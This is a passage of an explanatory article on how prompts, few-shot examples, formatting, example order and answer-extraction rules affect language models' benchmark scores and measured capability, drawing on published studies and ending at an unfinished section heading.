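# Few-shot prompting and provider guidance: what the evidence supports and how prompts affect measured AI capability

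## Prompts, benchmark scores and the elicitation gap

A large language model is a program that takes in text, called the prompt, and produces more text. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with known answers, and a model's score on it is usually the percentage it answers correctly. Developers quote these scores when they release a model, buyers use them to compare products, and governments use them to judge whether a model could be dangerous. Leading developers, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, also publish guides to writing prompts. One technique in those guides is few-shot prompting, which means putting a few solved examples before the question.

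Prompting advice matters for interpreting benchmark scores because the same model can score very differently on the same questions when only the prompt changes. A score therefore depends on both the model and the prompt, so drawing conclusions about the model alone requires care.

### One question, from prompt to score

*Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021) introduced GSM8K, a set of 8,500 grade-school word problems, of which about 1,000 are for testing. Each takes two to eight steps of elementary arithmetic. In one problem, reworded here, Beth bakes four batches of two dozen cookies and divides them equally among 16 people. How many does each person get? Four times 24 is 96, and 96 divided by 16 is 6.

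Software called an evaluation harness inserts this question into a template to make the prompt, sends the prompt to the model and collects the output. The output may be just "6" or a paragraph of working, so the harness needs a rule for finding the final answer (answer extraction). It then compares the extracted answer with the answer key. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022), a large collection of benchmarks that includes GSM8K, requires an exact match. The score is the average result across all the questions.

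The method used to extract a final answer from a model's output can decide whether the answer is marked right. If a model writes that 96 cookies among 16 people makes 6 each, taking the first number gives 96, which is wrong, while taking the last gives 6, which is right. Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, used a second prompt to get the final answer and tried two wordings of it. On StrategyQA, a set of questions that need several unstated inferences, one model scored 12.7% when the closing phrase was specific to the answer format. The same model scored 54.3% on the same questions when the phrase was "The answer is".

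The answer key can be wrong too. In another sample problem from Cobbe and colleagues, Tina buys 36 sodas for a party of six. Three people drink 3 each, two drink 4 each and one drinks 5, which leaves 14. The printed solution mistakenly counts 3 extra sodas as drunk and gives 11, so a model that answers 14 is marked wrong. Cobbe and colleagues estimated that fewer than 2% of their problems contain serious errors. Errors at that rate matter much more for a model scoring 97% than for one scoring 40%.

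### The same question in four prompts

Kojima and colleagues compared four ways of posing such a question. A zero-shot prompt states the task and gives no solved examples:

> Beth bakes four batches of two dozen cookies and divides them equally among 16 people. How many does each person get? The answer is

The second kind is also zero-shot, but it asks for a chain of thought, meaning written reasoning before the final answer:

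> Beth bakes four batches of two dozen cookies and divides them equally among 16 people. How many does each person get? Let's think step by step.

A few-shot prompt puts examples first. Here there are two, one adapted from GSM8K's training problems and one made up:

> Natalia sold 48 clips in April and half as many in May. How many did she sell altogether? The answer is 72.
>
> A bus has 30 people on it. Then 12 get off and 5 get on. How many are on it now? The answer is 23.
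>
> Beth bakes four batches of two dozen cookies and divides them equally among 16 people. How many does each person get? The answer is

The last kind has the same two examples with their reasoning written out:

> Natalia sold 48 clips in April and half as many in May. How many did she sell altogether? In May she sold 48 / 2 = 24. In both months she sold 48 + 24 = 72. The answer is 72.
>
> A bus has 30 people on it. Then 12 get off and 5 get on. How many are on it now? After 12 get off there are 30 - 12 = 18. After 5 get on there are 18 + 5 = 23. The answer is 23.
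>
> Beth bakes four batches of two dozen cookies and divides them equally among 16 people. How many does each person get?

The examples also help the harness's extraction rule find the model's answer, because they all end in "The answer is" and a number, and the model tends to copy that ending.

Kojima and colleagues ran prompts of these four kinds on GSM8K with text-davinci-002, an OpenAI model of the time:

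| Prompt | Correct on GSM8K |
|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 10.4% |
| Two examples, answers only | 15.6% |
| Zero-shot, "Let's think step by step" | 40.7% |
| Two examples with reasoning | 41.3% |

Nearly all of the gain came from getting the model to write out its reasoning. The score stayed at 15.6% when the number of answer-only examples rose from two to eight, but eight examples with reasoning raised it to 48.7%. A year earlier, Cobbe and colleagues had found a similar effect by changing the training instead of the prompt. A smaller model that they trained on GSM8K solved 20.6% of the problems when it wrote out a solution and 5.2% when they trained it to give the answer alone.

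These scores come from an older model, which scored 10% with one prompt and 41% with another because it had to be asked for its reasoning. Many current models produce reasoning without being asked.

### Base, instruction-tuned and reasoning models

In the first stage of training, a model learns to predict what comes next in a very large body of text, which produces a base model. If the prompt contains only Beth's question, the model could plausibly continue with an answer, but it could also continue with another exercise about cookies, because text like this often comes from worksheets. Two solved examples make it much clearer what sort of document the model is continuing. A base model may therefore need examples just to produce an answer in the right form, whether or not they improve its arithmetic.

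Developers turn a base model into an instruction-tuned model by training it further on requests and good responses, often with people's judgments of which of two responses is better. The resulting model treats a question as a request for an answer even without examples. Examples can still be useful, for instance to specify an unusual output format or to show where the line falls between two categories.

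This further training can also leave a model with knowledge that a chat prompt doesn't reveal. *Assessing the Impact of Language Disparity on Multilingual Linguistic Ability* (2026) tested such models on grammar in 101 languages, both directly and by asking questions through the chat interface. The models often did better on the direct test, mainly in languages with plenty of training text.

Reasoning models go through one more stage of training, usually reinforcement learning. The model writes long attempts at problems whose answers a program can check, and the training makes successful kinds of attempt more likely. Telling such a model to think step by step may add nothing, since it already does so, and a worked example might steer it toward a poorer method than its own. Evaluators can vary the reasoning effort, a provider's setting for how much the model thinks before it answers. The International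 Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from a group of nine countries and the European Union, notes that more effort generally improves results and raises costs, by amounts that depend on the subject.

The same prompt can therefore suit three models unequally. An answer-only, zero-shot prompt may put a base model at a disadvantage for reasons that have little to do with its arithmetic ability, but may barely affect a reasoning model.

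### Defining the gap

Elicitation is evaluators' term for everything they do to draw out a model's ability. The AI Security Institute, the British government body that tests advanced models, lists several techniques in *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*: prompts that encourage the model to break down a task, tools such as a Python interpreter, choosing the best of several answers, and programs that let a model work in repeated steps. The institute cites research in which elicitation techniques improved performance about as much as five to twenty times more training compute would.

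Let $c$ stand for one complete configuration: the template, any examples, the reasoning effort, the tools, the number of attempts and the extraction rule. For a benchmark $b$ with questions $q_1,\dots,q_n$ and correct answers $a_1,\dots,a_n$, the score of model $m$ is

$$S(m,c,b)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}\big[x_c(m(p_c(q_i)))=a_i\big]$$

Here $p_c$ builds the prompt, $m$ produces the output and $x_c$ extracts the answer. The bracket counts 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. (If the model's output varies from run to run, $S$ is the average over runs.) Now let $C$ be a stated set of allowed configurations, and let $c_0$ be the one behind the reported score. The elicited capability is the best score in the set, and the elicitation gap is the distance from the reported score up to it:

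$$E_C(m,b)=\max_{c\in C}S(m,c,b),\qquad G_C=E_C(m,b)-S(m,c_0,b)$$

Two models will serve as an example. Every number in this table is invented, and cost is in arbitrary units per question.

| Configuration | Cost | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot, low effort (reported) | 1 | 62% | 70% |
| Two examples, low effort | 2 | 66% | 71% |
| Zero-shot, step by step, low effort | 3 | 71% | 73% |
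| Two examples with reasoning, low effort | 4 | 74% | 72% |
| Zero-shot, high effort | 12 | 83% | 78% |
| Zero-shot, high effort, majority of 16 answers | 192 | 87% | 80% |

With a budget of 5 units per question, $C$ contains the first four rows, so model A's elicited capability is 74% and its gap is 12 points. A budget of 20 adds the fifth row and widens the gap to 21 points, and a budget of 200 widens it to 25, although the model is the same. Enlarging $C$ can raise the maximum but never lower it, so a reported elicitation gap is incomplete without the methods and budget used.

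An evaluator can only estimate $S$ from a limited number of questions, and the highest of many estimates is likely to be inflated by luck. In *State of What Art?*, Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues (2024) scored models on 100 questions with each of about 240 wordings of an instruction. On a rhyming task, one model averaged 17% across the wordings and scored 74% with the best one. If all 240 were equally good and the true accuracy were 17%, luck alone would put the best score a little under 30% (assuming independent errors), so luck explains only a small part of that difference. Where the difference is smaller, luck could explain all of it. Mizrahi and colleagues therefore advise checking the winning prompt on new questions, and the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science calls tuning on the questions used for the final result one of the most common and consequential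 mistakes in elicitation.

### What a score proves, and about what

A high score shows that a model has an ability, but a low score doesn't show that it lacks one. If a model answers 74% of the questions correctly, it can answer about that many under those conditions. If it answers 10%, it may lack the skill, or the prompt may have failed to elicit it. The 10.4% scored by text-davinci-002 was measured correctly, but it greatly understated what the model could do with another sentence in the prompt. METR (2024), a nonprofit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, gives more mundane causes of low scores in its guidelines for evaluators, such as a bug that cuts off the instructions or a refusal that a little extra training would remove. A limit found today also may not hold. *The Elicitation Game* notes that people have sometimes found hidden abilities in models long after release.

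However, a high score is evidence of capability only if the score is valid. A model may have seen the answers in training, or the scoring program may accept wrong answers, and METR asks evaluators to check for both problems. Models can also guess correctly on multiple-choice questions. If $C$ includes very lenient rules for extracting answers, the maximum score over $C$ will be high for reasons unrelated to the model.

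*Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) raises a harder objection, that a well-designed procedure may give a model an ability it did not have before. Crediting the original model with that ability would then overestimate it. It is unclear whether prompts with examples reveal an ability or add one, since a model might learn a rule from the examples, and the distinction is even less clear if $C$ includes further training. The formal definition does not settle this, but it requires the evaluator to state what $C$ allows. The claim is then about what someone could get the model to do by those means, which is often what a safety assessment needs. METR aims to measure what a model could do after a moderate amount of further work, because someone who steals the model or a determined user might do that work. The European Union's code of practice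 for AI developers, as summarized in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), requires elicitation that matches both the abilities of likely misusers and the model's expected use.

Even a method for estimating the maximum needs a stated $C$. In *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models*, Spangher, Ho and colleagues (2026) build prompts from short fragments and estimate how much the undiscovered fragments would add. They use statistics from ecology, in which frequent repeat finds suggest that few new fragments remain. Halfway through a run, their forecasts of later improvement were off by about 5%. But the estimate covers only what their search would eventually find, and that search leaves out changes of tone or persona.

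Best obtainable performance is one of several quantities people want from a benchmark. Someone comparing models may want performance under one common prompt, $S(m,c_0,b)$ with the same $c_0$ for every model. Someone deciding whether to give a model to their staff wants performance in ordinary use, which is roughly the average of $S$ over the configurations people use, weighted by how often they use them. In the invented table, model B leads 70% to 62% under the common prompt, but model A leads 87% to 80% under the best configuration. If 70% of users type the plain question, 20% ask for steps and 10% turn the effort up, model A averages 65.9% and model B 71.4%.

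The score on a common prompt, the maximum over prompts and the average over prompts are not interchangeable. A common prompt holds conditions equal, but it may happen to suit one model, and the network's guidance warns that a badly fitting prompt reveals little about what a model could do. Mizrahi and colleagues argue that the maximum is the right number for a company that will build one tuned prompt into a product, and they recommend the average over many wordings to developers presenting a new model. *Efficient multi-prompt evaluation of LLMs* (2024) made that average practical, with a method that estimates the spread of scores over 100 templates using one to four times the computation needed to test a single template. An average over paraphrases still only approximates ordinary use, because real users also ask different questions, leave things out and choose different settings.

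Published scores often lack the details needed to tell which quantity they estimate. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) found that only 21.2% of full-text articles on reasoning models disclosed whether reasoning was on or off.

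## How examples in a prompt change a model's answers

Few-shot prompting became common with GPT-3, a base model that OpenAI introduced in 2020. It had 175 billion parameters, the numbers inside the network that training adjusts. Until then, developers who wanted a language model to do a particular task well usually trained it further on thousands of examples. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, left the parameters unchanged and put examples in the prompt instead.

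They tried each task zero-shot, with one example (one-shot) and few-shot, which here meant as many examples as the model could read at once. GPT-3 could take in 2,048 tokens, or pieces of words, which usually left room for 10 to 100 examples. Three of the results, as percentages correct:

| Benchmark | Zero-shot | One-shot | Few-shot |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 64.3 | 68.0 | 71.2 |
| WebQuestions | 14.4 | 25.3 | 41.5 |
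| LAMBADA | 76.2 | 72.5 | 86.4 |

TriviaQA and WebQuestions both test general knowledge. The examples were other questions from the same set, so they can't have supplied many of the missing facts, yet the score on WebQuestions nearly tripled. Brown and colleagues suggest that the questions in WebQuestions, or the style of their answers, were unlike most of GPT-3's training text and that the examples helped the model adapt.

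LAMBADA tests whether a model can predict the last word of a passage. Without examples, the prompt doesn't show that the next word must end the passage, so the model gives some probability to words that would continue the sentence. The few-shot prompt turned the passages into fill-in-the-blank exercises, which showed that the answer was a single word. Models of every size scored lower with one example than with none, perhaps because they needed several to recognize the pattern. Even a full set of examples lowered the smallest model's score by almost 20 points.

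Examples affect the answers only while they are in the prompt, because they don't change the model's weights. Researchers call this effect in-context learning, but Brown and colleagues left open whether the model learns anything new from the examples or just recognizes a task from its training.

### What the examples contribute

Here is a short few-shot prompt for classifying film reviews:

> Review: The plot made no sense. Sentiment: negative
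>
> Review: I laughed all the way through. Sentiment: positive
>
> Review: I want my two hours back. Sentiment:

The examples in a prompt show what the inputs look like, which answers are possible, how to lay out an answer, and which answer goes with each input. In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) tested the effect of each by corrupting one at a time and keeping the others. They used 26 classification and multiple-choice datasets, six models with up to 175 billion parameters, and usually 16 examples per prompt.

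Giving the examples random labels lowered performance by only 0 to 5 percentage points, with an average of 2.6 on classification. Replacing the example inputs with unrelated sentences lowered it by 3 to 16 points in most set-ups. Using random English words as labels lowered it by 5 to 16 points when the model had to produce the label itself. In these experiments, the examples mostly showed what sort of input and answer to expect, and the model could already partly match inputs to answers.

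*Ground-Truth Labels Matter* (2022) challenged this result by fitting a line to accuracy against the percentage of correct labels in the prompt, using 17 classification datasets. Accuracy fell by about 0.31 points on average for each additional percentage point of wrong labels, and by 0.8 on a hate-speech dataset. At the average rate, random labels on a two-answer task would lower accuracy by about 15 points, since half of them would be wrong.

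Some of this disagreement comes from the choice of templates and measures, and some from averaging across datasets. A model that can barely do a task has little accuracy to lose when the labels are wrong. *Ground-Truth Labels Matter* found the lowest sensitivity to labels on datasets where the model hardly beat guessing. An average that includes many such datasets makes labels look less important than they are on tasks the model can do.

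The effect of examples also depends on the model's size. In *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, Wei and colleagues (2023) swapped the labels in the prompt, so that positive reviews were labeled "negative" and negative reviews "positive". They still scored answers against the true labels, so a model that followed the examples would score below 50%. With all the labels swapped, text-davinci-002, the model in Kojima and colleagues' comparison of four prompts, fell from 90.3% to 22.5%. Small models' scores hardly changed, and GPT-3 base models fell no lower than guessing. When the labels were "foo" and "bar", so that only the examples showed the rule, small models lost much more accuracy than large ones, which lost little.

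Google's instruction-tuned Flan-PaLM models learned the foo/bar rule better than the PaLM base models but were worse at following swapped labels. Measured against the original labels, PaLM's accuracy fell as low as 31%, while Flan-PaLM's never fell below chance. If newer models behave the same way, examples alone may not override the ordinary meaning of a familiar word, such as "urgent" when it is used for any message from a paying customer. A written definition or a neutral label would be safer.

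In *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*, Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023) distinguish task recognition, where examples tell the model which familiar task to do, from task learning, where the model learns a new rule from the examples. In their experiments, task learning improved with larger models and more examples, but task recognition did not. This fits another result from Min and colleagues, who saw little gain beyond eight examples. Their tasks were mostly familiar ones like judging sentiment, which a model can identify from a few examples.

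### Inferring which task is meant

Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, explain how task recognition could arise from training on ordinary text. A document usually keeps to one subject and style, so a model that predicts text well has to infer from the opening what kind of document it is. Examples in a prompt require the same kind of inference. In the paper's illustration, a prompt lists "Albert Einstein was German" and "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian" and then begins "Marie Curie was". On its own, the last phrase could continue with "a physicist", but after the two examples "Polish" is more likely.

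In the Bayesian account, the model behaves as if it weighed up the possible tasks, which Xie and colleagues call concepts. For a finite list of concepts $\theta$, its prediction is

$$p(\text{output}\mid\text{prompt})=\sum_{\theta}p(\text{output}\mid\theta,\text{prompt})\;p(\theta\mid\text{prompt})$$

The last factor is the probability of each concept given the prompt, and examples work mainly by changing it. Suppose (with invented numbers) that the model initially assigns 20% probability to "state the nationality" and 80% to "state the occupation", and that each example is ten times as likely if the concept is nationality than if it is occupation. The odds on nationality start at 1 to 4. One example raises them to 2.5 to 1, a probability of 71%, and a second raises them to 25 to 1, or 96%, so a third can increase the probability only slightly.

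This would explain why a handful of examples can bring most of the benefit, and why wrong labels may do little harm, since the inputs and the set of labels are also evidence about the task. For a simplified kind of training text, Xie and colleagues proved that prediction error approaches its minimum as the number of examples grows, if the intended concept is distinct enough from the others. Small networks they trained on synthetic text of this kind reproduced some of GPT-3's oddities, including sensitivity to the order of examples and cases where zero-shot beat few-shot.

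The proof assumes that the intended concept already occurs in the training text, so it is less informative about an arbitrary new rule, such as which inputs are "foo". There is also evidence that real models aren't strictly Bayesian. *AutoElicit* (2024) describes work in which language models violated the martingale property, which a Bayesian learner must satisfy when the order of the data carries no information. Under this property, if the learner draws further data from its own forecasts, those forecasts should stay the same on average. The Bayesian account may still be a good approximation of what a model does with examples.

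### Attention heads that copy patterns

Other researchers have looked for the parts of the network that use examples. Modern language models contain many attention heads, components that select earlier positions in a text and carry information from them to the current position. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, studied what they call induction heads, which continue repeated patterns. If "Marie Curie" appears early in a text and the model later reaches "Marie" again, an induction head makes "Curie" more likely.

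This takes two heads in different layers. The earlier one adds to each token a record of the token before it, so "Curie" is marked as following "Marie". When the model reaches the second "Marie", the induction head attends to the token with that mark, "Curie", and raises its probability of coming next. This works for any pair, including pairs that never occurred together in training.

Literal copying can't classify a new review, because the prompt doesn't already contain that review with a label. Olsson and colleagues therefore propose that similar heads match text more loosely. If the new review is "I want my two hours back", the head would copy the label that followed "The plot made no sense", an earlier review that resembles it in some respects.

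Olsson and colleagues studied 34 models during training and disabled individual attention heads more than 50,000 times. Induction heads formed at the same stage of training as a sharp improvement in the models' use of earlier text. Changes to the network's design that shifted when the heads formed also shifted when the improvement occurred, and disabling the heads in small models removed much of their ability to use earlier text. The researchers acknowledge that their evidence for large models was only correlational.

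Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, found that few-shot accuracy depends mainly on the attention heads that produce a function vector, a compact representation of the task. Adding this vector to a model's calculations can make the model do the task without examples. To find these heads, Yin and Steinhardt shuffled the labels in a prompt, replaced one head's output with its average output on correctly labeled prompts, and measured how much this restored the right answer.

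They then disabled sets of heads in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters and gave each model prompts with ten examples. Disabling the function-vector heads sharply reduced accuracy. Disabling induction heads while leaving the function-vector heads intact reduced accuracy about as much as disabling random heads, at least in models above a billion parameters.

The two results concern different abilities, so they conflict less than they seem to. Olsson and colleagues measured how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th, and Yin and Steinhardt confirmed that induction heads matter for this improvement in all but the smallest models. Many function-vector heads also start out as induction heads early in training, so copying may be a step toward the more abstract mechanism.

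*Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning* (2025) links the circuits to Pan and colleagues' distinction. Recognition heads identify the task and its possible labels, while learning heads push the model toward the correct label. Disabling the recognition heads made task recognition collapse, whereas disabling the learning heads mainly lowered accuracy. This division has not yet been shown to hold in today's much larger models.

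### Order and label bias

A few-shot prompt can work badly even when every example is correct. In *Calibrate Before Use*, Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021) tried each of ten sets of four labeled film reviews in all 24 possible orders on a version of GPT-3 with 2.7 billion parameters. Reordering the same examples could change accuracy from 54.3%, close to guessing, to 93.4%.

They traced much of this to three biases:

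- **Majority label:** the model favors the answer that occurs most often in the examples. On a test of factual recall with four examples, 50.2% of its answers repeated one of the four example answers, although a repeat was correct only 24.7% of the time.
- **Recency:** the model favors answers near the end of the prompt. After three positive reviews followed by one negative, it labeled nearly 90% of new reviews negative.
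- **Common tokens:** the model favors words that were frequent in its training text. When sorting encyclopedia entries into 14 equally common categories, it chose "book" 11 times as often as "artist".

The majority-label bias also explains why one example can be worse than none. With a single example, the model often just repeats its label.

Zhao and colleagues found that the combined effect was usually a simple shift toward one answer, which they could estimate and remove. They kept the examples but replaced the test input with a meaningless string such as "N/A". An unbiased model would rate this as equally likely to be positive or negative. For each label $i$, let $p_i$ be the model's probability on the real input and $p_i^{\text{cf}}$ its probability on the meaningless ("content-free") one. The corrected score is

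$$q_i=\frac{p_i/p_i^{\text{cf}}}{\sum_j p_j/p_j^{\text{cf}}}$$

Suppose the model assigns the meaningless input probabilities of 0.7 for positive and 0.3 for negative, and assigns a real review 0.6 and 0.4. Without correction, it labels the review positive. Dividing the review's probabilities by those for the meaningless input gives 0.6/0.7 = 0.857 for positive and 0.4/0.3 = 1.333 for negative. Dividing each result by their sum, 2.190, gives corrected probabilities of about 0.39 for positive and 0.61 for negative, so the label changes to negative. The correction raises the threshold for a positive label from 0.5 to 0.7, the probability of positive that the model gives an input with no content.

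Zhao and colleagues averaged the label probabilities the model gave when the input was "N/A", an empty string or a mask symbol. The correction raised average accuracy by up to 30 points and made scores vary less between prompts. But it requires the model's probabilities for each label, so someone who sees only the text of the answer can't use it.

A meaningless input can also introduce its own bias. *Batch Calibration* (2023) gives the example of deciding whether a sentence answers a question. If both are "N/A", the model may treat them as a match because they are identical. The correction would then penalize "match" for the wrong reason.

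Lu, Bartolo and colleagues (2021), in *Fantastically Ordered Prompts and Where to Find Them*, looked for example orders that work well in general and found none. They compared 24 orders of four examples on models from the smallest GPT-2, with 0.1 billion parameters, to the full GPT-3. One version of GPT-2 scored 88.7% with an order that gave a smaller version 51.6%. The rankings of the orders on the 2.7-billion-parameter GPT-3 and on the full model had a correlation of just 0.05. Order still affected scores with more examples. Zhao and colleagues' correction raised scores considerably but did not remove the effect of order either.

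Larger models did better on easy tasks. The full GPT-3 averaged 93.9% on film reviews, with a standard deviation of 0.6 points, but 71.2% on separating subjective sentences from objective ones, with a standard deviation of 7.3 points. *Order Matters* (2025), which compares the effect of order with the effect of choosing different examples, also reports that universally good orders are hard to find. A score from one set of examples in one order may therefore differ widely from the score that another set or order would give.

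### Formatting

Changing the layout of a prompt can affect the score even when the words stay the same. In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) wrote rules that generate equivalent layouts of a prompt. One layout might use "Passage:" and another "PASSAGE -", or the answer options might change from (A), (B), (C) to (I), (II), (III). The examples and their order stayed fixed.

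They sampled ten layouts for each of 53 tasks and computed the spread, meaning the best accuracy minus the worst. The median spread was 7.5 points across models and numbers of examples. The largest, which later papers often repeat, was 76 points, for Meta's LLaMA-2-13B. For GPT-3.5, with 320 layouts per task, the median was 6.4 points and the maximum was 56.

The layouts that worked well for one model often didn't work well for another, so the choice of layout could change which model scored higher. In a comparison of the 13- and 70-billion-parameter versions of LLaMA-2, when one model led by at least two points in one layout, the other led by at least two points in a second layout about 14% of the time. In most of those reversals, both differences were statistically significant, so two evaluators using different layouts could have reached opposite conclusions, each with good statistical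 grounds.

Prompt format seems to matter less for more capable models. He et al. (2024) compared plain text, Markdown, JSON and YAML prompts on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. According to the summary of their results in *Prompt Design at Scale* (2026), no format was best everywhere, and format affected GPT-4 less than GPT-3.5 but still affected it.

### How many examples to use

GPT-3 had room for at most about 100 short examples. By 2024, OpenAI's GPT-4o could take in 128,000 tokens and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro up to a million, enough for hundreds of examples or more. *Many-Shot In-Context Learning in Multimodal Foundation Models* (2024) tested both models on prompts that included images. On nine of ten datasets, Gemini 1.5 Pro improved roughly in line with the logarithm of the number of examples. This means each doubling adds about the same number of points, so going from 10 examples to 20 helps about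 as much as going from 500 to 1,000. GPT-4o also improved on most datasets, but much less steadily.

More examples can also make results worse. *The Few-shot Dilemma* (Tang, Tuncel and colleagues, 2025) calls this over-prompting. The study gave seven models up to 160 examples each and had the models sort software requirements into functional (what a program must do) and non-functional (such as how fast or secure it must be). On the larger of two datasets, GPT-4o, GPT-3.5-turbo, LLaMA-3.1-8B and Gemma-3-4B peaked at roughly 5 to 20 examples and then slowly declined. DeepSeek-V3 leveled off, Mistral-7B kept improving, and the smallest model, LLaMA-3.2-3B, got worse from the start.

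These curves don't isolate the effect of the number of examples, because Tang and colleagues picked the examples that shared the most distinctive words with each test sentence. The first five are the closest matches in the collection, and the hundredth is a much weaker one. The decline could come from the longer prompt, the less relevant examples or both.

Krazius, Schlippe and Libbrecht (2026), in *A Cross-Domain Evaluation of Prompting Techniques for Large Language Models*, used a fixed set of examples for all the questions in a dataset. They tested GPT-4o-mini on 200 questions from each of six datasets. The columns show the percentage correct with each number of examples:

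| Dataset | 0 | 100 | 200 | 300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elementary Math QA | 54.5 | 62.5 | 60.5 | 58.5 |
| Logical Fallacy Detection | 78.0 | 81.5 | 85.0 | 80.0 |
| Navigate (following directions) | 66.5 | 69.5 | 69.5 | 71.5 |
| BoolQ (yes/no questions about a text) | 90.0 | 88.5 | 88.5 | 88.0 |
| Social IQA (social situations) | 77.5 | 78.0 | 77.0 | 78.0 |
| Fact Checker | 80.5 | 81.5 | 86.5 | 85.5 |
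| Average | 74.5 | 76.9 | 77.8 | 76.9 |

The average gain over zero-shot was 2 to 3 points, and going from 100 to 300 examples added nothing. On BoolQ, the zero-shot prompt did best. With 200 questions, one point is two questions, so most of the differences within a row could be due to chance.

Krazius and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between the best configuration on a dataset and the runner-up. This result doesn't show whether examples beat no examples, because the runner-up was usually another prompt with examples. When they selected the five examples most similar to each question from a pool of 300, the average score was 78.3%, slightly higher than with any fixed set, and the prompt was far shorter.

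With very small numbers of examples, the pattern depends heavily on the model. Dwivedi and Soni (2026), in *When Does Few-Shot Prompting Help?*, asked five models to sort 200 news articles into four topics. They report F1, a score from 0 to 1 that penalizes both missed and wrongly assigned articles, averaged over the topics:

| Model | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Flash Lite | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.91 |
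| GPT-4o-mini | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.89 | 0.90 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.53 | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.55 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.88 | 0.69 | 0.82 | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.70 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.91 | 0.76 | 0.64 | 0.72 | 0.79 | 0.78 |

Llama 3.1 8B did poorly without examples and much better with one, while any number of examples made the two newer Llama models perform worse. Dwivedi and Soni treat these as distinct types of model behavior, but their design can't rule out that the differences come from which examples they used and how they ordered them. They always grouped the examples by topic, in one fixed order. A prompt with one or two examples also leaves at least two of the four topics without an example, the kind of imbalance that Zhao and colleagues found to bias GPT-3. Repeating the test with other examples in other orders would show how much of each pattern is due to the model.

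These results don't support recommending any fixed number of examples. Someone with a few dozen labeled cases can use some of them to compare prompts with zero, a few and many examples, then test the best prompt on the rest.

### How much of the sensitivity comes from scoring

Dwivedi and Soni's first results for Llama 3.3 70B were much lower than those in the table because their original extraction rule missed many of the model's answers, and it missed more as the number of examples grew. A more tolerant rule raised the measured score by up to 206%, or roughly threefold. Without that check, they would have mistaken a problem in their software for a much larger effect of examples.

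Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, argue that errors like this account for much of the published evidence of prompt sensitivity. They ran seven models on six benchmarks with 12 templates that differed in wording and answer format. They scored most of the answers twice, first by conventional methods and then with another language model as a judge. The judge saw the question, the correct answer and the model's response, and decided whether the two answers meant the same thing.

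For multiple-choice questions, the conventional method compares the probabilities that the model assigns to the options and never looks at a written answer. Under this method, the accuracy of Google's Gemma-2 on a set of science questions ranged from 25% to 90% depending on the template, with a standard deviation of 28 points. With the judge, the standard deviation was 0.5 points. (The paper also gives a range of 17 points under the judge, which is impossible with so small a standard deviation over 12 templates and may be a misprint for 1.7.)

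The rankings of the four open models on those science questions also became more consistent, with the average correlation between rankings from different templates rising from 0.30 to 0.92. On a mathematics benchmark, the conventional method already gave 0.96 because its rules recognized equivalent ways of writing the same expression. Scoring therefore does not require a language model as judge, but it must accept correct answers in unexpected forms.

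This weakens some of the earlier evidence. Sclar and colleagues mostly scored models by comparing the probabilities of the options, one of the methods that Hua and colleagues criticize. Their spreads were even larger when they required the output to begin with the expected answer. Some of the 7.5-point median spread may therefore come from the scoring method. Label bias is harder to explain this way, because when GPT-3 repeated an answer from its examples on a factual question, it gave a wrong answer that a fair judge would also reject.

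A model's total score can also stay nearly the same when its individual answers change, because gains on some questions offset losses on others. Hua and colleagues had people check answers to 50 questions from each benchmark under all 12 templates, using one model per benchmark. On 27% of the questions, correctness depended on the template, so a person who asks just one of those questions may get a right or a wrong answer depending on the wording. That share was 48% for GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions. On the same benchmark, the rankings of the four open models had an average correlation of only 0.50, even with the judge. The 12 templates varied wording and answer format, so they don't test the effects of example order.

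There is little evidence on the leading models of 2026. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (October 2026) describes prompt sensitivity as well documented, but the measurements it reviews include a 45-point gap between the best and worst prompts for Llama-2-70B-chat, a model from 2023. The new tests by Krazius and colleagues and by Dwivedi and Soni used small or older models. The survey *From GPT-3 to GPT-5* (2026) suggests that later models may not need carefully written examples but can still be sensitive to phrasing, the requested output format and the available tools.

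## Examples and reasoning models: when they help and when they hurt

GPT-3's few-shot prompts mostly paired questions with answers and no reasoning. In 2022, Jason Wei, Xuezhi Wang and colleagues added written reasoning to each example so that the model would write out its own reasoning before answering. In Kojima and colleagues' tests, text-davinci-002 solved about three times as many GSM8K problems with eight examples that included reasoning as with eight that gave only answers. Examples with reasoning became the standard prompt for mathematics benchmarks, and developers still used them for the official results of some new models in 2024, as Pushkin, Jiang and colleagues (2026) note in *Soft Guidance Starts to Outperform CoT Prompting as LLMs Improve*.

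A model that already writes out its reasoning has less to gain from being shown how. The Chinese company DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1 in January 2025. According to *From Harm to Help* (Wang, Liang and colleagues, 2025), DeepSeek was concerned that the usual few-shot prompts could even lower such models' scores, and it ran its own evaluations without examples.

A model can score lower with examples because it solved fewer problems, or because it solved just as many but wrote its answers in a form that the harness didn't recognize. Someone who wants to use the model should care only about the first cause, so evaluators need to separate the two before they can conclude much about reasoning.

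### Wrong answers and missed answers

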